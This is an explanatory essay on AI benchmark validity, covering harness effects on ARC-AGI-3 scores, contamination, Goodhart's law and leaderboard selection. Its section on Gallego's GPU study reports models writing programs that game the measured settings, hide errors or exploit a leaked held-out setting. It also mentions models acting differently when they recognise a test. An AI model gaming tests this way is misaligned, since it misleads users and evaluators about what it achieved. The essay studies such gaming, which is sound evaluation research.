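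All these models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and stronger models had smaller gaps on some of the tasks, so the 2025 rates are weak evidence about current systems. An evaluator still has to test separately whether each new model can define a concept and whether it can use it, because a small gap in one model does not guarantee a small gap in the next.

### Faults in published benchmarks

Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024 to find out how carefully benchmark designers attend to validity. Their 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 papers that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one area.

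| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they set out to measure | 78% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53% |
| Reused items from existing benchmarks, at least in part | 43% |
| Required a particular output format, which can itself cause failures | 21% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare models | 16% |
| Chose items only because they were readily available | 12% |
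| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Of the definitions the papers gave, 48% were contested. Reusing items from an existing test has less obvious dangers. The AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on the AIME therefore doesn't predict how well it will handle more awkward numbers.

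The review covers what designers wrote, so a benchmark whose paper never mentions validity may still be good. Most papers had a single main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some used in claims about AGI.

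Better practice would fix many of these faults, but *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) had already argued that no dataset can measure general vision or general language understanding, because any dataset is finite and somebody chose its contents at a particular time and place. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The paper compares datasets that supposedly measure general abilities to this museum, which has a room for carrots, a room for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

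Raji and colleagues' two main examples are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and GLUE, a set of English language tasks. ImageNet's categories range from individual dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". About 45% of its pictures came from the United States and roughly 1% each from China and India. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and narrowed them down partly by licensing and file format. Raji and colleagues say that adding more categories or tasks would not make such benchmarks better tests of broad ability. They want benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks, and other methods, such as error analysis, for questions about broad ability.

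A finite sample isn't a problem if someone draws it at random from a well-defined population, such as all sums of three-digit numbers. But nobody can draw a random sample from "language understanding", because nobody has specified what it contains. The objection is therefore strongest against the most general claims. A cognitive profile with ten domains makes narrower claims than a single score for general intelligence, but a domain such as "reasoning" is still very broad.

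### Faults in individual questions

A well-designed benchmark can still contain bad items, with ambiguous wording, a wrong answer in the key, or a grader that rejects a correct answer such as "96.12". To find them, Hu, Liang and colleagues (*Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026) rank six models from weakest to strongest, ask each model every question 20 times, and check whether the success rate on each question rises with model strength.

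Suppose that the weakest model answers a question "correctly" 18 times out of 20 and the strongest only twice. The strong model may have a blind spot, but the key may also be wrong. The method flags an item if a reversal this large would be unlikely under a steady or rising success rate. The flagged shares, across three different sets of six models, were:

| Benchmark | Subject | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|
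| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 48–58% |
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | 27–32% |
| GSM8K | Primary-school word problems | 4–28% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 4–8% |

The threshold flags up to about 5% of sound items by mistake, so chance alone could produce figures close to those for MATH. GPQA's figures are far higher, but they don't show that half its questions are defective, because the models were fairly small and a better model may be more likely to choose a plausible wrong option on a very hard question. GSM8K's range also shows that the figures depend heavily on which models are tested. Hu and colleagues found real faults when they inspected flagged items, and they recommend using the flags to decide which items a person should check first.

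### Invalid tests and gamed tests

A test with any of these faults gives misleading results even if no developer has tried to raise its score on it. Gaming is a separate problem, because it can spoil the results of even a valid test.

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, is an example of poor validity alone. One of its questions mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. A developer who improved a model's reasoning without trying to raise its BBQ score could therefore see that score rise and conclude that the model had become less biased. BBQ accuracy is often the only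 measure of bias that companies report for a new model.

GSM8K has the opposite fault. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but models have scored significantly lower on new questions of the same kind. Contamination probably raised their scores on the original questions without a matching rise in ability.

The two faults need different remedies. New questions in the style of GSM8K would bring an inflated score down to the model's real level. The same remedy wouldn't fix BBQ, because the score on new questions would be much the same as before and would still largely measure reasoning.

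## Testing the model alone or the model with its tools and memory

The same model can get very different scores on a test depending on whether it has tools and memory, even if the questions are new and the answer key is correct. GPT-5 got zero for long-term memory storage, but it would probably have passed some of the same tests if its harness had carried notes from one session to the next. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether they are testing the model alone or with tools, notes and stored context.

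### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues want to test memory without such help. They apply their term "capability contortion" to two common workarounds. One is to reread earlier work in a long context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The other is search, where the harness looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

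1. People use long-term memory to build on days and weeks of experience. A system that can't do this lacks part of general intelligence.
2. A model that can reread its earlier work or look up facts can do many tasks that people do from memory, even though it has stored nothing itself.
3. The workarounds fail on other tasks that memory would handle. Rereading is expensive, a very long input can overload the model's attention, and the method doesn't scale to weeks of accumulated work. Search finds facts in a database but doesn't build up experience.
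4. Success with a workaround therefore doesn't show that the system has memory, and a test of memory has to exclude workarounds.

A simple calculation partly supports the third premise. Suppose an office assistant reads 10,000 words a day and replies to 50 messages. After 250 working days, its record contains 2.5 million words. If it rereads the whole record before each reply, it reads 125 million words a day to do what a human colleague does by remembering. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real long-term memory might instead be a small module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as the model gains experience.

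They think search hides two weaknesses. Models can't reliably recall what they learned in training, so they make up facts. Models also don't build up a memory of private experience, which they consider the more serious weakness. Search may keep a model from inventing a battle in Napoleon's campaigns, but it won't supply what the user decided yesterday.

An obvious objection is that a substitute that works is an ability. If general intelligence concerns what a system can do, it shouldn't matter whether the system remembers a client through changed parameters or a file. It is also hard to distinguish a workaround from a genuine ability. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which lets it write out its reasoning before some answers. This uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in solving problems in a single step, but they don't call it a contortion. The two can't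 be distinguished by expense, since training a model is very expensive too. And some future AI may consist of several programs that are unimpressive separately, so switching one off would mean testing a different system.

This is a good argument against a rule that a file can never count as memory, but it doesn't address the third premise, which is about where the workarounds fail. An evaluator could test that premise by repeating the fictional botanist test but letting the system keep notes this time, and increasing the delay from two days to a month and then a year. If the notes worked as well as a person's memory at every delay, GPT-5's score of zero would be hard to defend as a score for the whole system. If they failed after a month, Hendrycks and colleagues would be right that the notes had only looked like memory.

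### Testing the whole system

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would test the system as a whole, including any built-in tools. They expect isolating the model to become impractical, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. They also think a score for the model alone will become less informative, since people will use the model with its tools. Human brains also have specialised parts, and we call a person intelligent without testing each part separately.

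Burnell and colleagues concede that this creates difficulties. The intelligence that evaluators attribute to a model will depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search, not its memory. They have no general solution and say that evaluators must consider the problem for each test. At the very least, they want human participants to have the same tools as the AI system.

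The term "built-in" is also ambiguous. A commercial chatbot comes with a harness, but a model that anyone can download may come with none, so the evaluator has to choose one. Developers may also offer the same model through several products with different tools, so evaluators who report a score for "the system" have to specify which product they tested.

### Two settings and GPT-5.6 Sol

ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games that scores a system on how few actions it needs compared with people, has shown how much a harness can affect performance. The leading models could hardly play in the benchmark's first months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize examined 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning, and found that winning a level often didn't help a model with the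 next one. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions with a mistaken idea of what clicking did. It kept acting on that idea in the second level, where it no longer worked, and never recovered.

Its successor, Opus 4.8, scored 1.5%. According to posts reproduced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, ARC Prize had by then reworded its standard prompt to "explicitly invite carry-forward context", so the standard conditions were changing too.

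GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026. OpenAI found this puzzling in a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, and looked through its attempts. Two features of the harness turned out to be responsible for much of the trouble:

- The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and conclusions behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.
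- When the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. Sol then lost its early moves as well.

OpenAI ran Sol again with two settings it already used in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The second, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it when the record grows too long. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

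A model that remembers what it has worked out can save a lot of work. Suppose a model needs 3,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, to work out the rules of a game, and another 200 to choose each move. If it keeps its conclusions, a game of 200 moves takes 43,000 tokens. If it has to work out the rules again before every move, the same game takes 640,000 tokens, and the model could get the rules wrong each time.

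ARC Prize replied that its official scores use standardised settings, without features specific to one company, to make the comparison fair. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the remaining dispute was over whether ARC Prize had connected to the models through an older type of interface that lacked some features. If so, the shared set-up may have been less neutral than it looked, because a missing feature does the most harm to models trained to use it. OpenAI says it trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning.

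The Decoder's headline said that OpenAI claimed to have beaten Claude Opus 5, then the leading model. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2% on the private games, tested at only one reasoning level because time was short. Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, which are easier. Under the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones. Because the 30.2% and 38.3% scores come from different games and different harnesses, we can't tell from them which model is better.

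### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the private games in two ways. In the standard harness, the model writes notes for itself and carries forward the ones it wants to keep. The provider adapter uses the features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's reasoning in a form that the evaluators can't read, and compacts long conversations. Each run used one of six levels of reasoning effort (costs are to the nearest $1,000):

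| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

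With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning level, even with reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, its score was always far lower and depended heavily on how much it reasoned. The adapter was also cheaper at every level. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

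Astra took good notes in the standard harness. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. But anything it left out of its notes was lost at the next move. This may explain why Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little, the oddest result in the table. A model that can't reason privately has to think in the visible text, and some of that thinking may survive in the notes, but a model at the low setting may think privately and lose that thinking. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, and with only one published result for each setting, some of the difference could be chance.

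ARC Prize now reports both scores, which it considers useful for different questions. The standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer intended. ARC Prize found that Astra, using the adapter at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level.

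OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web did the same and described Astra as equal to people on that basis. Its 6 September correction, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, gives Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8% as the like-for-like comparison. Buntz (2026) had avoided the mistake in R&D World on 3 September by leading with the standard score.

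Even on the standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as Sol. It was also far ahead with reasoning retained, since the nearest available figure for Sol is 38.3%, and that was on the easier public games. But comparing 99.9% with 7.8% attributes the effect of the changed harness to the new model. Readers could easily make the same mistake from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in one column without naming the harness.

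### Results from November 2026

By November, several models were close to the maximum score if they could keep their reasoning. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first to reach 100% with the provider adapter. The gaps between the harnesses remained large:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
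| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | See below |

Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness, almost 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize also lists a score of 97.7% for Fable 5.2 but doesn't specify the harness. If that score came from comparable conditions, GPT-6.2 Astra led when the models could keep their reasoning, and Gemini 4 Argon was level with Fable 5.2, despite trailing it by 31 points on the standard harness.

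One explanation is that Fable 5.2 writes better notes for itself and the three models learn the games about equally well. Another is that the models differ in how well they learn, but the games are too easy to reveal the difference when the models have their full memory. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations. In deciding which model is best, the choice of harness matters more here than the choice of model.

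Other teams went further than preserving reasoning and gave models tools. ARC Prize tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar experiment with Claude Opus 5, run by Strands Agents in a harness it produces. The harness recorded every move in a log file that the model could search, and the model wrote 734 small programs over 25 games. Strands Agents compares its 99.95% with the model's official 30.2%. Like OpenAI's comparison in July, this one appears to mix different games, because the official score is for the private games and 25 is the number of public ones.

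Tools can also make up for a weaker model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system around an openly available model for ARC Prize's annual competition, where entries run without internet access on limited hardware. The system kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs, and scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard. It learned to play the games only through its files and context, without any training on the test games, though Hendrycks and colleagues might well call this a contortion.

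### When a harness is an unfair aid

A harness can help a system without making its score misleading. The score becomes misleading when the harness supplies part of what the test was meant to measure, or when the score would not carry over to new tasks. Evaluators can check whether the harness contains knowledge of the specific tasks, whether someone chose it from many because of its score, and whether it gives help that the human test-takers lacked.

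**Knowledge of the tasks.** Instructions that mention keys and doors, or a tool for solving a particular kind of maze, would spare a model some of the work of discovering an ARC-AGI-3 game's rules. For example, ARC Prize's technical paper on the benchmark reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had developed on a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness seems to have helped where its designers' ideas happened to fit the game.

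OpenAI's two settings easily pass this check, because they contain nothing about the games and the company uses them for all kinds of work. Strands Agents' harness is harder to judge. Searching files and running programs are general abilities, but the company adapted parts of its set-up from PRO-LONG, whose developers had worked with ARC Prize on testing this benchmark. ARC Prize accepts such entries on its community leaderboard if they are "general purpose and reproducible", according to the rules falcor84 quotes in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*. But developers report their own scores on the public games, and ARC Prize normally doesn't verify them. A run on games the developers had never seen would be much better evidence.

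When a team picks the harness with the best score, that score tends to overstate how good the harness is, even if nobody put any knowledge of the games into it. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good harnesses. Each would score 50% in the long run, but luck typically moves a single result by about 5 points in either direction. The best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, then fall back to about 50% on new games.

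OpenAI looked for a fault because Sol's score was low, and it might not have looked as hard if the score had been surprisingly high. This mild form of selection matters little here, because the settings were already standard in OpenAI's products and ARC Prize later found a large effect with a different model on private games. OpenAI also had six results to choose from for Astra. TNW reports that a draft of the announcement gave 98.6%, which matches the result at maximum effort, while the published version used the highest of the six. The difference is about one point, compared with 37 points between the harnesses.

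Selection is a greater concern in competitions. Faisal reports that teams submitted 98,208 entries to ARC Prize's two 2026 contests. Frieder reports the scores of his best submissions. The ARC-AGI-3 winner scored 72.6% in the final results, below Frieder's score on the public leaderboard. Either selection or a harder set of games would produce a gap like this.

The human testers had no scratch pad and couldn't run programs, but they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. Letting a model keep its reasoning between moves therefore gives it something every tester had, and the harness OpenAI criticised in July took that away. The standard harness gives a model more than the testers had, because it can keep written notes, but also less, because it has to forget everything else.

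The provider adapter is therefore the fairer of the two for a comparison with people. PRO-LONG, Strands Agents' harness and Frieder's system all fail this check because they let the model write programs. ARC Prize accordingly treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Those results can't support a claim that the model learns as efficiently as a person, but they are relevant to a company that wants to buy a system with those tools. Evaluators could also repeat the human tests with notebooks and programming tools, as DeepMind's equal-access rule would require.

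| Harness | Knowledge of the games | Chosen by score | More help than the testers had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | No | Notes, but less memory |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | None | Slightly | No |
| PRO-LONG and Strands Agents | Possibly some | Unclear | Programs and files |
| Harness developed on a few public games | Probably | Unclear | Probably |
| Frieder's competition system | Fitted to the contest | Yes | Programs and files |

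A harness can be fair in one test and a capability contortion in another. Compaction is reasonable on ARC-AGI-3 because nobody has to remember a game after finishing it, and the human testers had at most 30 minutes for each one. In the test with the botanist, a saved summary could substitute for the ability the evaluator wants to measure. We therefore can't infer from GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% how it would score on memory storage.

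## What benchmark gaming is and is not

Benchmark gaming occurs when a benchmark score rises without a matching improvement in the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, because the system was fitted to the test or the published result was chosen for its score.

Suppose a model's score on a reading benchmark rises from 60% to 80% between two versions. Its score on new reading tests of similar difficulty, which the developer did not prepare for, rises only from 60% to 65%. About 5 points of the benchmark gain then reflect better reading and the other 15 reflect gaming, though the same training can produce both.

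The condition about fitting excludes validity problems, such as a BBQ score that rises because a model reasons better. Specialisation isn't gaming either. Ho and colleagues treat the Claude models' unexpectedly good results on software repair as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses on code. If the models did become better at code, the scores are legitimate.

### Why intent is not part of the definition

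A developer can game a benchmark by accident, even though the word "gaming" suggests cheating. People who rely on an inflated score make the same mistake whether the developer copied the test questions on purpose or a web crawler happened to collect them. Outsiders also rarely know what a developer intended, so a definition that required intent would leave most cases undecided.

Intent still matters for other purposes. A customer who learns that a company deliberately trained on a test has reason to distrust its next announcement too.

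### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind gaming is Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), researchers have only recently tried to formalize the law mathematically.

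Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use the term "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and the proxy that stands in for it. In AI testing, the goal is the ability and the proxy is the score. They distinguish four mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest scores also selects for luck | A developer publishes the best of 20 runs |
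| Extremal | The relationship fails at extreme values | The last few points depend on guessing the wrong answers in a faulty key |
| Causal | Raising the proxy directly leaves the goal unchanged | Good answers tend to be long, so a developer trains a model to write longer ones |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the proxy | A company that wants publicity trains on the test questions |

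El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, state the law in terms of a simple equation:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure, G is the goal, and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Suppose models' abilities and the discrepancies follow bell curves with standard deviations of 10 and 5 points, respectively. The correlation between score and ability is then 0.89. A model that scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 16 points above average in ability, even if nobody has cheated.

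The damage depends on how common very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are. If discrepancies follow a bell curve, the correlation between measure and goal among the top scorers shrinks extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. If very large discrepancies are fairly common, the correlation can fall to zero, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak form of Goodhart's law. It can even become negative, which they call the strong form, and pushing the measure higher then harms the goal.

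By one estimate, even with a correlation of 0.99 across all candidates, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. People who look only at the first few places on a leaderboard are much more selective than that. Leaked test questions could produce the dangerous kind of discrepancy between score and capability, which is close to zero for most models and very large for a few.

### Test questions in the training data

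*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked for contamination in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. An exact duplicate contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate poses the same problem in other words, so learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For example, two programming exercises may both ask for a function that flattens a nested list but share almost no text.

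One of Olmo 3's training sets contained exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. This was probably an accident, since a developer who wanted to cheat would be unlikely to publish the evidence, and the team has since fixed the error.

Semantic duplicates were more widespread. The researchers found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Developers usually filter their data by searching for shared strings of text. Together, the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of the MBPP ones.

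To measure how training on duplicates of benchmark questions affects scores, researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark's questions and tested it on both halves. MuSR consists of reasoning problems told as stories.

| Benchmark | Duplicates used | Gain on the duplicated half | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact or semantic | About 20 points | About 20 points |
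| ZebraLogic | Exact | 11.5 points | 6.5 points |
| MBPP | Exact | 17 points | 9 points |
| MBPP | Semantic | 2 points | 7 points |

Memorising answers can't explain the gains in the last column, because the model had not trained on those questions. Yet its scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this "shallow generalization", meaning that the model improves across the whole benchmark but not at the wider ability. Even when only 4 in 10,000 training examples were semantic duplicates, about the rate they estimated for real training data, scores on unduplicated MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points.

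The evidence that the wider ability stayed the same is weaker. Olmo 3 scored 28%, close to guessing, on the comparison benchmark for MuSR, and the one for ZebraLogic consists of science questions. A modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up on either.

### Practising the format

A developer can remove every test question from the training data and still prepare a model for the test's format. For example, a model trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions learns to reply with a single letter and rule out implausible options. *Task Contamination* (2023) examined the instruction data used to turn the language model LLaMA into Alpaca and Vicuna. The data contained examples of some tasks that researchers later used as tests, and even a few examples could improve performance. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that rankings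 can mislead because the top model may just have had more exposure to the task.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) describes a controlled experiment with data from Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena. Visitors to this website type a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into chess-style ratings. The experiment compared three versions of a model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. With GPT-4o as the judge, it measured how often each version beat a fixed opponent on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from Arena users.

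| Share of Arena material | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena, but MMLU is a poor check of this because it mainly tests knowledge. Practice at answering people's requests could make a model much more helpful without teaching it any law or chemistry. Requests from people who don't use the Arena would have been a better comparison. The site's operator, Arena, also objects that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the result may not apply to its leaderboard.

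### Publishing the best of many attempts

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies tested many unreleased models on the Arena without having to publish all the scores. From January to March 2025, they counted 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google. Including the Arena's separate vision leaderboard, Meta's total was 43.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many variants can find a better model but also overstate how good it is. Suppose that 27 variants differ in true skill with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that luck in the voting adds an error of the same size. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 28 points above the average. Since skill and luck contribute equally, the winning variant is about 14 points better than average, and its score overstates its skill by the other 14. Finding a better variant is ordinary product development, so only the 14 points due to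 luck count as gaming.

Arena similarly argues in its defence that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that the part of a score due to luck disappears as new votes come in. It estimates that choosing among 50 variants with 3,000 votes inflates the score by about 11 points. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested much more inflation, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena points out that the figure depends on how much variation the researchers chose to put into the simulation.

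The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model to the Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference was noise because the margins of error overlapped. But a company that can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

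Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, became the best-known case. An experimental version of one of its models, Maverick, took second place on the Arena. The standard version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which adds that the differences between models' scores were often marginal. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025). Meta's launch message, which Willison also quotes, did attribute the Arena score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version", but readers could still easily mistake it for the score of the model they would download.

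The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains why length can mislead a judge. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so length goes with quality, but adding words doesn't make an answer more informative. When the Arena adjusted for length and formatting, the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth. That is still far above 32nd, so these features probably don't explain the whole difference.

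Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets. His denial doesn't rule out gaming, because choosing a special version for the leaderboard is a different form of it. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. When a table combines the best scores of several models, users can't get all of those results from any one model.

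Arena defended its rules by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that a company can test dozens of models and then release the one with the highest score.

### Exploiting the scoring

A system can also raise its score by taking advantage of how a test works. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, studied this with programs that run on graphics processors. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had to speed up existing programs for 22 tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. Each run went as follows:

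1. The model received a task description and a working program, and wrote a revised version.
2. The harness ran the new version on three settings, such as three sizes of input, and measured its speed and correctness.
3. If the new version scored higher, it replaced the old one. The model saw the measurements and tried again, for 10 to 15 rounds in total.
4. At the end, the harness tested the surviving program on a held-out setting, whose results the model had never seen.

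The task descriptions required programs that would work on any setting, and nobody told the models to cheat. In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured settings. Sixteen of these programs (30%) failed on the held-out setting, where they either gave wrong results or were not at least 5% faster.

Gallego identifies four failure modes. In the table, 1× is the speed of the original program.

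| Failure mode | What the program does | Example, measured speed | Same example, held-out speed | Failed wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Uneven tuning | Runs fast on the measured settings and neglects others | 8.14× (Opus 4.7) | 0.90× | 9 |
| B: Hidden errors | Gives wrong results in a part that the measured settings never use | 36.5× (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Wrong results | 2 |
| C: Leaked setting | Contains a special route for a held-out setting named in the task description | 10.4× (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 15.7× | None, because these programs pass |
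| D: Overfitting | Uses a method that suits only the measured data | 6.87× (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1.02× | 3 |

The remaining two failures were benign: the programs were real improvements, but the original already ran about as fast as the hardware allowed on the held-out setting. Gallego divides the 16 failures into 11 gamed (modes A and B), three overfit and two benign. By the definition at the start of this section, the three overfit programs also count as gaming, because their measured gains came from fitting the test. The benign cases show that a gain can fail to carry over without any gaming.

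Mode C happened because three task descriptions accidentally named the held-out setting. When Gallego removed this information and repeated those tasks, the special routes depending on it disappeared. One of GPT-5.5's programs had passed at 2.31× with the information, but its replacement ran at 0.68×. The leak had hidden a failure, so the 30% rate understates the problem.

The experiment also shows why intent is a poor basis for defining benchmark gaming. GPT-5.5 justified one shortcut with the words "since the benchmark sizes are already known". Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared part of a program, which doubled its speed on the measured settings but cut it to a third of the original on the held-out one. The model's recorded reasoning over ten rounds never mentioned the held-out kind of calculation. Both programs would have caused trouble for a user, regardless of what the models intended.

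Very little feedback is enough to inflate a score. In one of Gallego's theoretical examples, a program can recognise 12 equally common kinds of test case, and the benchmark contains 48 cases drawn at random, so some kinds will be overrepresented by chance. Six yes-or-no comparisons, one for each pair of kinds, show which kind in the pair is more common in the benchmark. The program can then run fast on those kinds and slowly on the others. In simulations, this raised its benchmark score by about 14 points out of 100 without changing its average score over all possible cases.

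The 30% rate is a rough estimate, because Gallego used one type of chip and ran each combination of model and task once. An AI model, Claude Fable 5, classified the failures, and a second AI grader agreed in 15 of 21 cases. The evidence that these types of failure exist is stronger, since anyone can inspect the published programs. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which can make a score misleading even if the scoring is sound.

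### When preparation becomes learning

A student who works through ten years of past papers learns the subject, how the examiners phrase their questions, and how to divide her time. Suppose her mark rises by 20 points on that exam and by 15 on a different exam in the same subject. At least 5 points probably came from tricks that work only on the first exam. The other 15 could include gains from general exam technique, which would help with both. Manheim and Garrabrant use a similar example, in which a teacher trains general test-taking skills and the scores on two tests become less closely related. Measuring how much the student has learned would require a task that isn't an exam.

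Some benchmarks come with an official training set. Training on it breaks no rules, but the score can still exaggerate the model's ability. If a model trained on one kind of logic puzzle improves on new puzzles of that kind, the gain supports a developer's claim that the model can solve such puzzles. It may not support a claim that the model reasons better, because the gain may be the shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues describe.

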